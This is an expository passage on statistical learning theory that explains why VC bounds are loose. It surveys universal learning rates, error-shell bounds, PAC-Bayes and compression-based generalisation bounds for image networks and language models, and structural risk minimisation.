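*How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (Cohn and Tesauro, 1992) reports that the curve for the real-valued tasks was also within a small constant factor of a bound. That bound is a limit of about d/m on the average error of a particular kind of algorithm, not the bound computed for the running example. Cohn and Tesauro point out that strictly it may not apply to networks trained by back-propagation. Under the Gaussian model, we would expect a factor close to 1, since the typical error is 0.625·d/m. At 500 examples and 50 dimensions, d/m is 10%, the Gaussian model's typical error is 6.3%, and the absolute VC bound is 64%.

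### The gap they didn't find

Two groups of physicists had offered an explanation for exponential curves. Suppose we list the true error of every network with a given architecture, counting each error in proportion to the volume of weight space that has it. Each training example has probability ε of ruling out a network with true error ε. If some networks have zero error and all the others have error at least g > 0, the proportion of the others that remain after m examples shrinks at least as fast as $(1-g)^m$, and the curve is exponential.

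Cohn and Tesauro looked for such a gap on the majority task and found none. They suggested that there might still be an "inductive gap", meaning that training for some reason avoids nearly perfect networks. If there isn't one, either the theory doesn't apply to back-propagation or something else produces the exponential learning curve.

A short calculation supports their claim about the gap. A small change in the weights can make a linear unit wrong on exactly one of the $2^{50}$ possible inputs, which is an error of about $10^{-15}$, so there is no gap in the strict sense.

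The same calculation suggests another reason for the fast decline. The sum of 50 binary digits is a whole number, so a threshold of 25.5 is at least 0.5 away from every input's sum. If each weight is off by a random 5% and the threshold is readjusted, the unit misclassifies about 0.05% of binary inputs. The same disturbance gives an error of 1.6% on real inputs, whose sums can be arbitrarily close to 25. Nearly perfect weights are therefore much easier to find in the binary case, even without a gap.

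### The bound follows the worst distribution at each sample size

A VC bound can give a learning curve the wrong shape partly because it has to hold for all distributions, and the worst distribution may differ at each sample size. For example, a class might contain only two classifiers, one that always outputs 0 and one that outputs 1 only on a single special input. The second is correct, but the algorithm picks the first unless a training example contradicts it.

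If the special input has probability p, the algorithm is wrong with probability p until that input appears in the training sample. Its average error after m examples is $p(1-p)^m$, which falls exponentially in m for every fixed p. The last column gives the largest average error over all p.

| Examples | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Worst p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.0090 | 0.0010 | 0.035 |
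| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.0037 | 0.0009 | 0.0037 |
| 1,000 | about $10^{-47}$ | 0.0000004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

The error is largest at p = 1/(m + 1), where it is about 1/(2.7m). So a bound that holds for every p can't shrink faster than 1/m, even though no single p has an error that follows a 1/m curve.

Haussler (2017), in *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework*, describes the worst-case result as the upper envelope of all the learning curves. No experiment with one data source can show this envelope. He argues that even an exact calculation of the worst case would overestimate the typical error, and that the available formulas also have inflated constants. He concludes that the basic theory is not good for predicting learning curves. One could analyse a specific distribution instead, but he warns that the results may be unreliable if the real distribution is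 slightly different.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) worked out in *A Theory of Universal Learning* which shapes learning curves can take when the distribution is fixed. They call a class learnable at rate R if some algorithm has an average error of at most C·R(cm) after m examples, for every distribution with noise-free labels. Unlike in the worst-case theory, the constants C and c may depend on the distribution. They proved that, apart from trivial cases, every class has one of three best possible rates: exponential, 1/m, or arbitrarily slow. "Arbitrarily slow" means the error still goes to zero, but no single rate holds for all distributions.

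The rate at which error falls depends on a game between a learner and an adversary. In each round, the adversary names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary declares the prediction wrong. The adversary must always leave some classifier in the class that agrees with all the labels so far. If no strategy lets the adversary continue forever, the class is learnable at an exponential rate.

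Two classes of thresholds on a line both have VC dimension 1 but different learning rates. If the cutoff can be any real number, the adversary can always name a point between the largest known 0 and the smallest known 1, so the game never ends and the rate is 1/m. If the cutoff must be a whole number, the first 1 leaves only finitely many cutoffs, so the game soon stops and the rate is exponential. For classes where the adversary can go on forever, a harder version of the game, in which the adversary names more inputs in each round, determines whether the rate is 1/m or arbitrarily slow.

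A class can be learnable at an exponential rate even when its VC dimension is infinite. For example, suppose the inputs are divided into separate blocks of 1, 2, 3, … points, and the class contains every classifier that outputs 1 on a subset of one block and 0 elsewhere. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite and the VC bound is vacuous at every sample size. But one input with label 1 identifies the block, which leaves finitely many classifiers and makes the exponential rate possible.

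These are rates for the best algorithm. A VC bound covers every algorithm that minimises training error, and such algorithms can learn more slowly. Hanneke and Xu (2025) study the slowest of them in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, and Hanneke and Moran (2026) give the best rates for noisy labels in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*. With noisy labels, the rate applies to the difference in error between the learned classifier and the best one in the class.

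| Class | Noise-free, best algorithm | Noise-free, slowest minimiser of training error | Noisy, best algorithm | Noisy, slowest minimiser of training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | exponential | exponential | exponential | exponential |
| Whole-number thresholds | exponential | 1/m | just short of exponential | faster than 1/√m |
| 1 on a single whole number, 0 elsewhere | exponential | (ln m)/m | just short of exponential | faster than 1/√m |
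| Real thresholds | 1/m | 1/m | faster than 1/√m | faster than 1/√m |
| All functions of a real number | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow at best | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow at best |

For any class with a finite VC dimension, a VC bound on how much worse the learned classifier is than the best one shrinks like 1/√m at best. For any fixed distribution, the real excess error shrinks faster than 1/√m, meaning that the excess divided by 1/√m goes to zero, at a rate that depends on the distribution. The ratio of the bound to the real excess therefore grows without limit as m increases.

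The worst-case rate is still correct for some classes. Bousquet and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Antos and Lugosi showing that, for every d, there is a class of VC dimension d such that any algorithm has error of at least about d/(2m) on some fixed distribution, at infinitely many sample sizes m.

These rates don't give usable numbers, because their constants depend on the unknown distribution. They also don't fully explain the experiments that Bousquet and colleagues and Hanneke and Xu cite as motivation. The majority task has a finite class, so its curve must eventually be exponential. But the proof for finite classes relies on the smallest non-zero error, about $10^{-15}$ here, so it guarantees an exponential decline only from around $10^{18}$ examples, whereas Cohn and Tesauro saw one within 500.

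### Sorting the classifiers by their error

The bound's curve can have the wrong shape for a second reason, even when the distribution is fixed. The standard proof treats every classifier with an error above ε as if its error were exactly ε. It therefore treats a classifier that is wrong half the time as if it were as likely to fit the training data as one whose error is just above ε.

Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, drop this simplification for finite classes. Assume first that the correct classifier belongs to the class F. A classifier with true error ε gets all m training examples right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Sort the classifiers into "error shells", with $Q_j$ classifiers of error $\varepsilon_j$ in shell j. By the union bound, the chance that any classifier with an error above ε survives is at most

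$$\sum_{j:\,\varepsilon_j>\varepsilon}Q_j(1-\varepsilon_j)^m\;\le\;|F|\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The right-hand side is the standard bound for a finite class, and it uses only the total number of classifiers. The 95% limit from either side is the smallest ε for which that side is at most 0.05.

Take a version of the running example in which each of the 50 weights must be +1 or −1. Physicists call this the Ising perceptron. The class has $2^{50}$ planes. With Gaussian inputs the error is again the angle to the correct plane divided by 180°, so a plane with j wrong weights has the error

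$$\varepsilon_j=\frac1\pi\arccos\left(1-\frac{2j}{50}\right),\qquad Q_j=\binom{50}{j}.$$

The nearest shell contains 50 planes with an error of 9.0%, and the largest contains about $10^{14}$ planes with an error of 50%. These are the 95% limits for a plane without training errors:

| Examples | Standard bound for a finite class | Bound from error shells |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
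| 80 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 85 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 90 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 |

With 90 examples, the shell bound guarantees that only the correct plane is left, while the standard bound still allows an error of 34%. The absolute VC bound is above 1 for all sizes up to 90. A plane from the nearest shell survives 90 examples with probability 0.0002, so we expect 0.01 survivors among the 50 planes in that shell. The shell of planes with 50% error contributes almost nothing despite its size, since each of them survives with probability $2^{-90}$. To rule out any error, the standard bound assigns the nearest shell's survival probability to all $10^{15}$ planes, which gives about $10^{11}$ expected survivors.

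### Where the sudden drops come from

Each term of the sum multiplies the large number of classifiers with a given error ε by the small chance that any one of them fits all m training examples. Haussler and colleagues study this sum when the number of weights, N, is large and the number of examples per weight, α = m/N, is fixed. The logarithm of the number of classifiers at error ε, divided by N, then approaches a smooth curve s(ε), which they call the entropy. The negative logarithm of the chance of fitting every example, also divided by N, is −α ln(1 − ε), the energy. At errors where the energy exceeds the entropy, almost certainly no classifier fits all the examples, so the upper limit on the error is the largest ε at which the two curves cross.

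For the Ising perceptron, the entropy curve is a single hump that is zero at ε = 0 and highest at 50%. The energy curve is nearly a straight line from the origin and gets steeper with more data. With little data, the two curves cross far to the right of the peak. The crossing moves left slowly as α grows, reaches the peak at α = 1, and then moves faster. At α = 1.448 the line just touches the hump at an error of about 25%. For any larger α it lies above the hump everywhere, so the limit on the error jumps from about 25% to zero. With entropy curves that have several humps, the limit can drop in several stages.

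Gardner and Derrida had already found the value 1.448. The error must reach zero by the point where its upper bound does, though it need not drop suddenly. Replica calculations put the actual jump for a random consistent plane at α = 1.245, which agrees with exhaustive computer searches for up to 32 weights. Haussler and colleagues also construct, for nearly any entropy curve, a class whose worst consistent classifier follows almost the same curve as their bound, so the drops are not an artefact of the method. The standard bound for finite classes predicts perfect learning only at around $N^{3/2}$ examples.

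A second example is even more extreme, and shows that the shape can depend on which classifier is correct. The inputs are 1,000 random binary digits, and each classifier outputs 1 if all the digits in some chosen subset are 1. If the correct answer is always 1, the right subset is empty, and each training example rules out every subset containing a digit that was 0. This eliminates half of the remaining digits on average. The shell bound guarantees with 95% confidence that only the correct classifier is left after 15 examples, while the standard bound needs 1,005 examples for the same guarantee. But if the correct answer is always 0, the shell bound falls only like (ln α)/α, where α is now the number of examples divided by $\log_2 N$.

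Noise tends to smooth out the drops. Haussler and colleagues extended the method to classes that don't contain the correct classifier. For the Ising perceptron, their bound still has a jump when the best plane in the class has an error below about 1.2%. Above that, the curve declines gradually. If the noise is in the inputs instead, the threshold is about 2%. This smoothing may be one reason a sudden drop to zero error is rare in measurements on real data.

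### What the sorting costs

To compute $Q_j$ we need to know the input distribution. In the example with binary digits we also need to know the correct classifier, which is what the algorithm is trying to find. For the Ising perceptron we don't, because symmetry makes all targets equivalent. The class must also be finite, because in an infinite class a shell can contain infinitely many classifiers, and the sum then diverges.

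Kowalczyk and colleagues avoided the second restriction by combining the shells with the VC proof. They grouped the labellings of the training and ghost samples by number of errors, as Kowalczyk and Ferra did for networks. The standard VC bound and the bound of Haussler and colleagues are both cruder special cases of the resulting inequality.

For lines through the origin in the plane, the true error can be computed exactly if the inputs have no preferred direction. After m training examples, the worst line without training errors has an average true error of exactly 1.5/(m + 1). The standard VC bound, in the form that Kowalczyk and colleagues use, stays above 1 until m reaches about 30. For classes of larger dimension, it takes about 12 examples per unit of VC dimension to fall below 1. Converted to a bound on the average error, it is 0.39 at 100 examples, compared with a true value of 0.015.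 At 1,000 examples it is 0.052, compared with 0.0015, so the ratio rises from 26 to 35.

For these lines, only two labellings have any given number of errors, except that just one has no errors and just one is all wrong. Putting those counts into the sorted sum gives an average of at most about 4/m, which is less than three times the true value and has no logarithm. Kowalczyk and colleagues then tried to avoid exact counts by describing the shell sizes with a single parameter. Depending on its value, the curves ranged from a 1/m decline to a sudden drop. In both of their examples, some of these curves came close to those from the exact counts. However, they drew the one-parameter curves by setting an unknown constant to 1, so these are approximations and not guaranteed bounds.

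## Bounding what the learning algorithm produces, with neural networks as the test

Sorting the classifiers by their error reduces how much the bad ones add to the bound, but the sum still covers the whole class. This is because step 1 of the proof replaces the classifier the algorithm picks with the worst one in the class. Neural networks are the hardest test of this step. A large network can produce almost any labelling of its training data, yet training on real data usually gives a classifier with a low true error. The true error therefore depends almost entirely on which of the possible classifiers the algorithm returns.

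### Counting only the algorithm's own error patterns

Bottou measured how much we gain by leaving out the classifiers that training never produces. The experiment used 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the 60,000-parameter network mentioned at the start. For each of 1,000 random splits of the images into 500 for training and 500 for testing, Bottou trained the network from the same initial weights. The median training error was 0.075 and the median test error 0.14.

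This set-up needs no ghost sample, because the aim is only to bound the error on the other 500 images. As in the standard proof, only the split is random, and a network matters only through its error pattern, the list of images it gets wrong. If N patterns are possible, the union bound and the tail inequality imply that, for at least half of the splits,

$$\frac{|\text{test error}-\text{training error}|}{\sqrt{\nu(1-\nu)}}\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4N)}{500}},$$

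where ν is the error on all 1,000 images. With a training error of 0.075, this gives the following limits.

| Number of error patterns N | Limit on the scaled gap | Limit on the median test error |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| $10^8$ | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| $10^{20}$ | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| $2^{1000}$ | 2.36 | 1.25 |

The last limit sets ν(1 − ν) to its maximum of 1/4. The standard argument uses the last row, but the proof also works if N counts only the patterns the algorithm produces over all possible splits, since these always include the pattern of the network from the actual split. An N of 62 would match the observed errors.

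The real count is far higher. Bottou trained on 18,000 random splits and got 18,000 different patterns. If there were only $10^8$ patterns, all equally likely, the chance of seeing no repeats would be about 20%, as in the birthday problem. So the algorithm produces more than $10^8$ patterns, with about 80% confidence. The only certain upper limit is the number of splits, about $10^{299}$, which is hardly better than $2^{1000}\approx10^{301}$.

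More than $10^8$ patterns can behave like 62 because they are very similar. Two of them typically disagree on about 75 of the 1,000 images, compared with about 180 if the same number of errors fell on images at random. Most images are always classified correctly or always misclassified, whatever the split. Large gaps therefore tend to occur on the same splits for many patterns, but the union bound counts each pattern separately.

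Bottou reduced the overlap by covering the patterns with balls. A ball of radius c contains every pattern that differs from its centre on at most c images. Changing one entry of a pattern changes the gap between the two halves by 1/500, so the centre's gap is at most c/500 smaller than that of any pattern in the ball. We can therefore apply the union bound to the centres alone and add c/500 to the limit. After 10,000 splits, one ball of radius 120 covered all the patterns, while a radius of 50 took 3,317 balls. At radius 50, the limit on the median test error is about 0.28, if we ignore the small chance that a new pattern falls outside all the balls. Bottou reports limits within a factor of two of the observed error.

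This is a big improvement on 1.25, but the method is impractical because it takes thousands of training runs, and Bottou concedes that computing the test error directly takes a fraction of the time. The guarantee is also weaker than a VC bound, because it covers only splits of these 1,000 images. Bottou gives the example of a polynomial whose degree grows with the number of examples, which might do well when trained on half of the data and still overfit when trained on all of it.

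### Why VC bounds fail for large networks

The VC dimension of a plane through the origin equals its number of weights. For networks, depth matters too. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) covers networks whose units compute piecewise linear functions, such as the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. With W weights in L layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between

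$$c\,WL\ln(W/L)\quad\text{and}\quad C\,WL\ln W$$

for some constants c and C. He and Tao (2020), in *Recent advances in deep learning theory*, trace the earlier upper limits back to one by Goldberg and Jerrum of order W².

These dimensions are too large for any realistic amount of data. The absolute VC bound needs about 2.7 examples per unit of VC dimension to fall below 1, and about 18 to fall below one half. Now take a language model with a billion parameters in 20 layers. The usual recipe for spending a computing budget well gives it about 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. Ignoring the logarithm and the constants, its VC dimension is also about 20 billion, so the bound is vacuous even if every token counts as an independent example. Tokens in the same document aren't independent, and these models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.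 (Language models aren't piecewise linear, so this is only a rough guide.)

A 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the same point. They replaced the labels of training sets with random ones and found that ordinary networks could still fit them almost perfectly. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network must be flexible enough to produce almost any labelling of those inputs. If it can produce all of them, the number of labellings on 2m points is at least $2^m$, and the absolute bound is at least $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, or 83%, however large m is. Replacing the growth function with the annealed entropy doesn't help, because the inputs in the experiment were ordinary training data.

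He and Tao credit this experiment with starting the recent wave of theoretical work on deep learning. They also note that such bounds grow with network size, although larger networks often do better in practice.

### Can a bound on the algorithm's own outputs fail?

Researchers responded by looking for properties that trained networks share, such as weights of limited size, and deriving bounds for only the networks with those properties. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested bounds of this type on a five-layer network with 1,024 units per layer. They trained it on MNIST, one image at a time, until it got 99% of the training images right by a fixed margin. As the number of training examples $m$ grew, the test error fell roughly as $1/m^{0.43}$, but the bounds rose as $m^{0.68}$ because the weights moved further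 from their starting point. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

They then asked whether any class, however small, could work. To find the tightest possible bound, they discarded an unlucky set of training samples with total probability δ and kept only the classifiers that the algorithm produces on the remaining samples. The bound is the largest gap between true error and training error over any of these classifiers and any of the remaining samples. For it to be small, a classifier trained on one of these samples must also have an error close to its true error on all the others.

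Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part, which is a short fixed vector multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), and a noise part with a very large number of independent Gaussian coordinates. The algorithm starts from zero weights and takes one step, which adds up all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Define the score of an input as its label times the classifier's output, so that a positive score means a correct answer. With 1,000 noise coordinates per training example, the scores come out as follows, each with a standard deviation of about 1:

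- a new input scores 4, from the signal alone;
- a training input scores 36, because its own noise is part of the weights and adds 32;
- a training input with its noise multiplied by −1 scores −28.

The classifier gets about 1 in 25,000 new inputs wrong, but it gets every mirrored training input wrong. The mirrored sample is as likely as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. If we discard samples with a total probability of 5%, both a sample and its mirror image remain with probability at least 90%. The classifier trained on one has an error of 100% on the other, so the tightest bound is close to 1.

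Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units. The two classes were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They trained the network on between 4,000 and 65,000 points, and the test error fell steadily with more data. Then they moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The new sample has the original distribution, but the network misclassified every point in it. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training points.

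Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem is about constructed examples, in which every classifier in the restricted class has a small true error. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) overstates this result by describing it as a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed class must be vacuous in deep learning, because such classes contain networks that memorise noise. Nagarajan and Kolter also say they haven't ruled out that uniform bounds could work for training with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

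### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

In the example, the classifier's error on the mirrored sample is much higher than its true error. This gap is in the harmless direction, because an upper limit on the true error only has to exclude classifiers that look better than they are. No classifier in the restricted class can look much better than it is, since all of them have a tiny true error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply to one-sided bounds, but they argue that nearly all existing techniques bound both directions and that making them one-sided isn't easy. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one direction, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

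*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) suggests considering only classifiers with no training errors. One-sided and two-sided bounds are then the same, because a training error of zero can't exceed the true error. This also removes the mirrored pairs, because a classifier that gets the whole mirrored sample wrong isn't in the class for that sample. The class now depends on the data, so this is a weaker kind of uniform convergence.

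Bottou's count also depends on the data, and it still works in the linear example. The training and test examples are pooled and then split in half. If the number of noise coordinates is much larger than m², every classifier trained on either half classifies the other half perfectly. The only error pattern is then the one with no errors, and the mirrored samples are not part of the count.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep a fixed class but apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned classifier. For any substitute Q, which can be a random classifier, the average gap splits into three parts:

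$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat f)-\hat R(\hat f)]=\mathbb{E}[R(\hat f)-R(Q)]+\mathbb{E}[R(Q)-\hat R(Q)]+\mathbb{E}[\hat R(Q)-\hat R(\hat f)].$$

Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle part. The other two parts measure how much the substitute differs from the original in true error and in training error.

In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on strings made by flipping every bit of a training input, and only if the flipped string is not also in the training sample. With 50 bits and 2,000 examples, its true error is at most about $2\times10^{-12}$. Yet the class of such classifiers has a VC dimension of at least 2,000, and the largest two-sided gap between training and true error over the class is almost 1.

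The substitute discards the first k bits of every training input and redraws them at random for each prediction. It then almost never produces the exact mirror image, so its error on the mirrored sample falls to about $2^{-k}$. Its true error is the same on average as the original's. Discarding 25 of the 50 bits gives a bound of about 0.05% on the expected true error. So uniform convergence does explain the low error here, but choosing which information to discard took knowledge of the problem. In the paper's linear regression example, the substitute is the fit to noise-free training labels, which nobody has in practice.

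*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) questions whether the two-sphere effect matters for more realistic data, in which the direction of an input also carries information. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the effect does not conflict with the classical theory. Uniform convergence is necessary for learning a class under every distribution, but it can still fail to explain why one algorithm does well on one distribution.

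### Charging only for the chosen classifier

Some bounds avoid the problem by making the penalty depend on the classifier that the algorithm picks. The simplest version modifies the union bound for finite classes, which gave each of the N classifiers an equal share δ/N of the allowed failure probability. The shares can be unequal, as long as we fix them before seeing the data and they add up to at most δ.

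A code provides a convenient set of shares. Suppose we can write down each classifier as a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. Then giving a classifier with an L-bit description a share of $\delta\,2^{-L}$ keeps the total within δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

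A classifier with a short description gets a tight generalisation bound, however many other classifiers there are. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses that any training method can be used to select the classifier.

For the running example, we can round each of the 50 weights to one of 64 levels, which takes 300 bits. Rounding turns the plane by about 1.5°, which typically causes about 17 errors on the 2,000 training examples if the inputs are Gaussian. The exact binomial limit for 17 errors in 2,000, with a failure probability of $0.05\times2^{-300}$, is about 13%, compared with 16.5% for the hypergeometric VC bound. Coarser rounding would shorten the description but cause more errors.

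Sample compression uses the training examples themselves as the description. At most 50 of the 2,000 examples determine the largest-margin plane, so we can specify it by naming 50 examples. For any particular choice of 50, the other 1,950 played no part in constructing the plane and work like held-out data. A plane with a true error of ε gets all of them right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{1950}$. Taking the union bound over all choices, we need

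$$\binom{2000}{50}(1-\varepsilon)^{1950}\le 0.05,$$

which gives a limit of 11.3%, whatever the distribution. Bottou notes that Chervonenkis already knew a rough version of this idea before the VC theory. He also suggests a link to his own experiment, where only the images that switch between right and wrong from split to split seem to matter.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the coding idea to a spread of classifiers. We choose a prior P, a probability distribution over classifiers, before seeing the data. Training then yields another distribution Q, and the bound limits the average error of a classifier drawn at random from Q. The version that He and Tao give is

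$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{true error}]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{training error}]+\sqrt{\frac{KL(Q\|P)+\ln(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on classifiers to which P gives low probability. If a network works about as well after small random changes to its weights, Q can be wide and the penalty small, so the bound in effect does not penalise digits of the weights that make no difference.

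The methods differ in which losses of the VC proof they avoid and in what they cost.

| Method | Losses avoided | Loss that remains | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the algorithm's own error patterns | Ghost sample, growth function, Sauer–Shelah formula, most of the worst-classifier step | Union bound over very similar patterns | Thousands of training runs; covers only splits of one data set |
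| Covering the patterns with balls | The same, and part of the union bound | Union bound over the centres | Adds the radius of the balls to the limit |
| Code length | Ghost sample, growth function, Sauer–Shelah formula; also the tail inequality if the limit is binomial | Union bound, at a rate set by the chosen classifier's description | Applies to the compressed classifier; a bad code gives a bad bound |
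| PAC-Bayes | Ghost sample, growth function, Sauer–Shelah formula, much of the overlap between similar classifiers | Tail inequality, in the version above | Applies to a randomly drawn classifier; depends on the prior |
| Sample compression | Ghost sample, tail inequality, growth function, Sauer–Shelah formula | Union bound over subsets of the examples | Works only if a few examples determine the classifier |

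### Image networks

Dziugaite and Roy obtained an informative bound for a neural network in 2017 by searching for the distribution Q that minimises a PAC-Bayes bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports that standard compression methods later gave the first informative bound for MobileNet, an image network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. By 2022, a better compression method had brought the bound on the error rate down to 40.9% for a network called MobileViT. That is still high, but guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would be wrong 99.9% of the time. Most of these results hold only for a compressed or randomised version of the network.

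The bounds are much lower on easier data. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) places the prior on the distribution of the data instead of the weights, so the penalty doesn't depend on the number of parameters. For deep convolutional networks, it bounds the test error at 8.8% to 9.4%, while the actual test error is 0.8% to 1.0%. A standard PAC-Bayes bound, with the prior on the weights, is 45.2% even for a linear model with 7,850 parameters.

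The new bounds are about ten times the test error. The hypergeometric VC bound was off by a similar factor for a plane in 50 dimensions, so the progress is that the new bounds are non-vacuous for networks where a VC bound is vacuous.

### Language models

Language models pose a further difficulty because the independent units of their training data are whole documents rather than tokens. One way round this is to treat the text as a sequence and bound how much the loss on each token would vary if we redrew that token and kept the preceding text. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 1/7.

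Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a code-length bound of this kind. Let C be the description length of the model in nats divided by the number of training tokens, V the number of different tokens, and Σ a measure of how much the loss varies. Apart from negligible terms, the limit exceeds the training loss by

$$C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+\text{the loss from rounding the weights}.$$

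The term √(2C) accounts for mixing the model's predictions with a little uniform guessing, which prevents infinite losses. Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with one parameter per 20 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. C is then about 1/9, and the four terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, which total about 1.8 nats. Adding a training loss of around 2 gives a limit of 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for random guessing.

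They also evaluated the bound on the Pythia family of open models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using 4 bits per parameter. They left out the largest model because the rounding had failed. The bound fell as the models grew. But most of the penalty comes from the terms in C, which don't fall if the number of bits per parameter stays the same.

A shorter description is therefore the main way to improve the bound. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortens it by describing how to train the model instead of listing its weights. A teacher model trains on real text. At each step, a student model uses a fixed random seed to generate a numbered series of possible training batches from its own predictions. The teacher's probabilities determine which batch the student trains on, and the code records only that batch's number. If the two models nearly agree, the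 chosen batch usually comes early in the series, so its number is short. Anyone with the seed, the untrained student and the list of numbers can repeat the training and get the same trained student.

At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter, and less for larger models. By the arithmetic above, 1 bit per parameter reduces the penalty from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats. The resulting bound is tighter than the one from an idealised 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy. With the data fixed at 2 billion tokens, the bound and the measured loss both fall as the model grows. For models that train repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound is lowest after about one pass and then rises, which correctly predicts gradual overfitting.

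Nagarajan and Kolter asked in 2019 for a bound that is small, varies with network size as the real error does, and applies to the trained network without modification. Requential coding does well on the first two. But the guarantee covers the student, which learned from the teacher's samples, so to bound an existing model we would first have to train a copy. Finding the code length takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. Writing out the code would take far too long, but the bound only needs the code to exist. The code length also includes information that the student learned early and later forgot.

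All of these token-level bounds cover new tokens in the contexts of the training text. Finzi and colleagues expect good performance on those tokens to carry over to new documents, but they haven't proved it.

A stronger prior is available if a large model is already trained and only a small part of the system depends on the new data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* covers models trained on tasks with checkable answers, and describes only the change from the pre-trained weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes to choosing a prompt, the text that instructs a model. If all prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 have equal prior probability, the penalty on 100 examples is above 1, so the paper uses more informative priors. For language models that grade other models' answers, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation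 Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a version of the bound with a free parameter that we can tune on the training data without increasing the penalty.

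## Choosing between models by minimising a VC bound

Vapnik also proposed using the bound to choose between model classes. This is less demanding than certifying a single classifier, because the bounds can all be far too high as long as the best class has the lowest one.

### The procedure

Structural risk minimisation has four steps.

1. Before looking at the data, fix a nested sequence of classes with increasing VC dimension. For planes, class d might contain those that use only the first d features.
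2. In each class, find the classifier with the lowest training error.
3. Add the penalty that the VC bound gives for that class.
4. Keep the classifier with the lowest total.

Along the sequence, the training error falls and the penalty rises, so the total usually has a minimum somewhere in between.

The bound has to hold for all the classes at once, so with 50 classes we compute each class's bound at δ/50. For 2,000 examples and d = 50, this raises the penalty by only 0.3 percentage points. Letting the data choose the features raises it more. If someone searches for the best 10 of 50 features, the class is a union of about $10^{10}$ smaller classes, which raises the capacity term from 70 to 93 and the penalty from 0.193 to 0.221.

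The method comes with a guarantee. If the bounds hold, the true error of the selected classifier is at most its total, which is at most the total of any other class. The lowest training error in a class is at most that of the class's best classifier, which is in turn at most its true error plus the penalty. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, put these steps together for a simplified version of Vapnik's rule:

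$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\min_d\big\{\text{lowest true error in class }d+2\,\text{penalty}(d)\big\}.$$

The method's true error is therefore at most about twice the penalty above what someone could achieve if they knew the lowest true error in every class. When the penalty is 37 points, that gap could be as large as 74 points, so the guarantee is very weak.

### When a loose bound still chooses well

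The penalty estimates the gap between true error and training error in each class. The same class still minimises the bound if the penalty overstates every gap by the same amount, or if we multiply the whole bound by a positive constant. Multiplying only the penalty can change the ranking, because it adds more to large classes than to small ones.

Suppose we have 2,000 training examples. Class A has VC dimension 10 and a training error of 0.10, and class B has VC dimension 50 and a training error of 0.02. At 95% confidence, the absolute bound, which is the training error plus a penalty, is 0.10 + 0.193 = 0.293 for A and 0.02 + 0.370 = 0.390 for B, so we would choose A. B's penalty is 17.7 percentage points higher, while its training error is only 8 points lower. Multiplying both penalties by any factor below about 0.45 (8/17.7) would reverse the choice.

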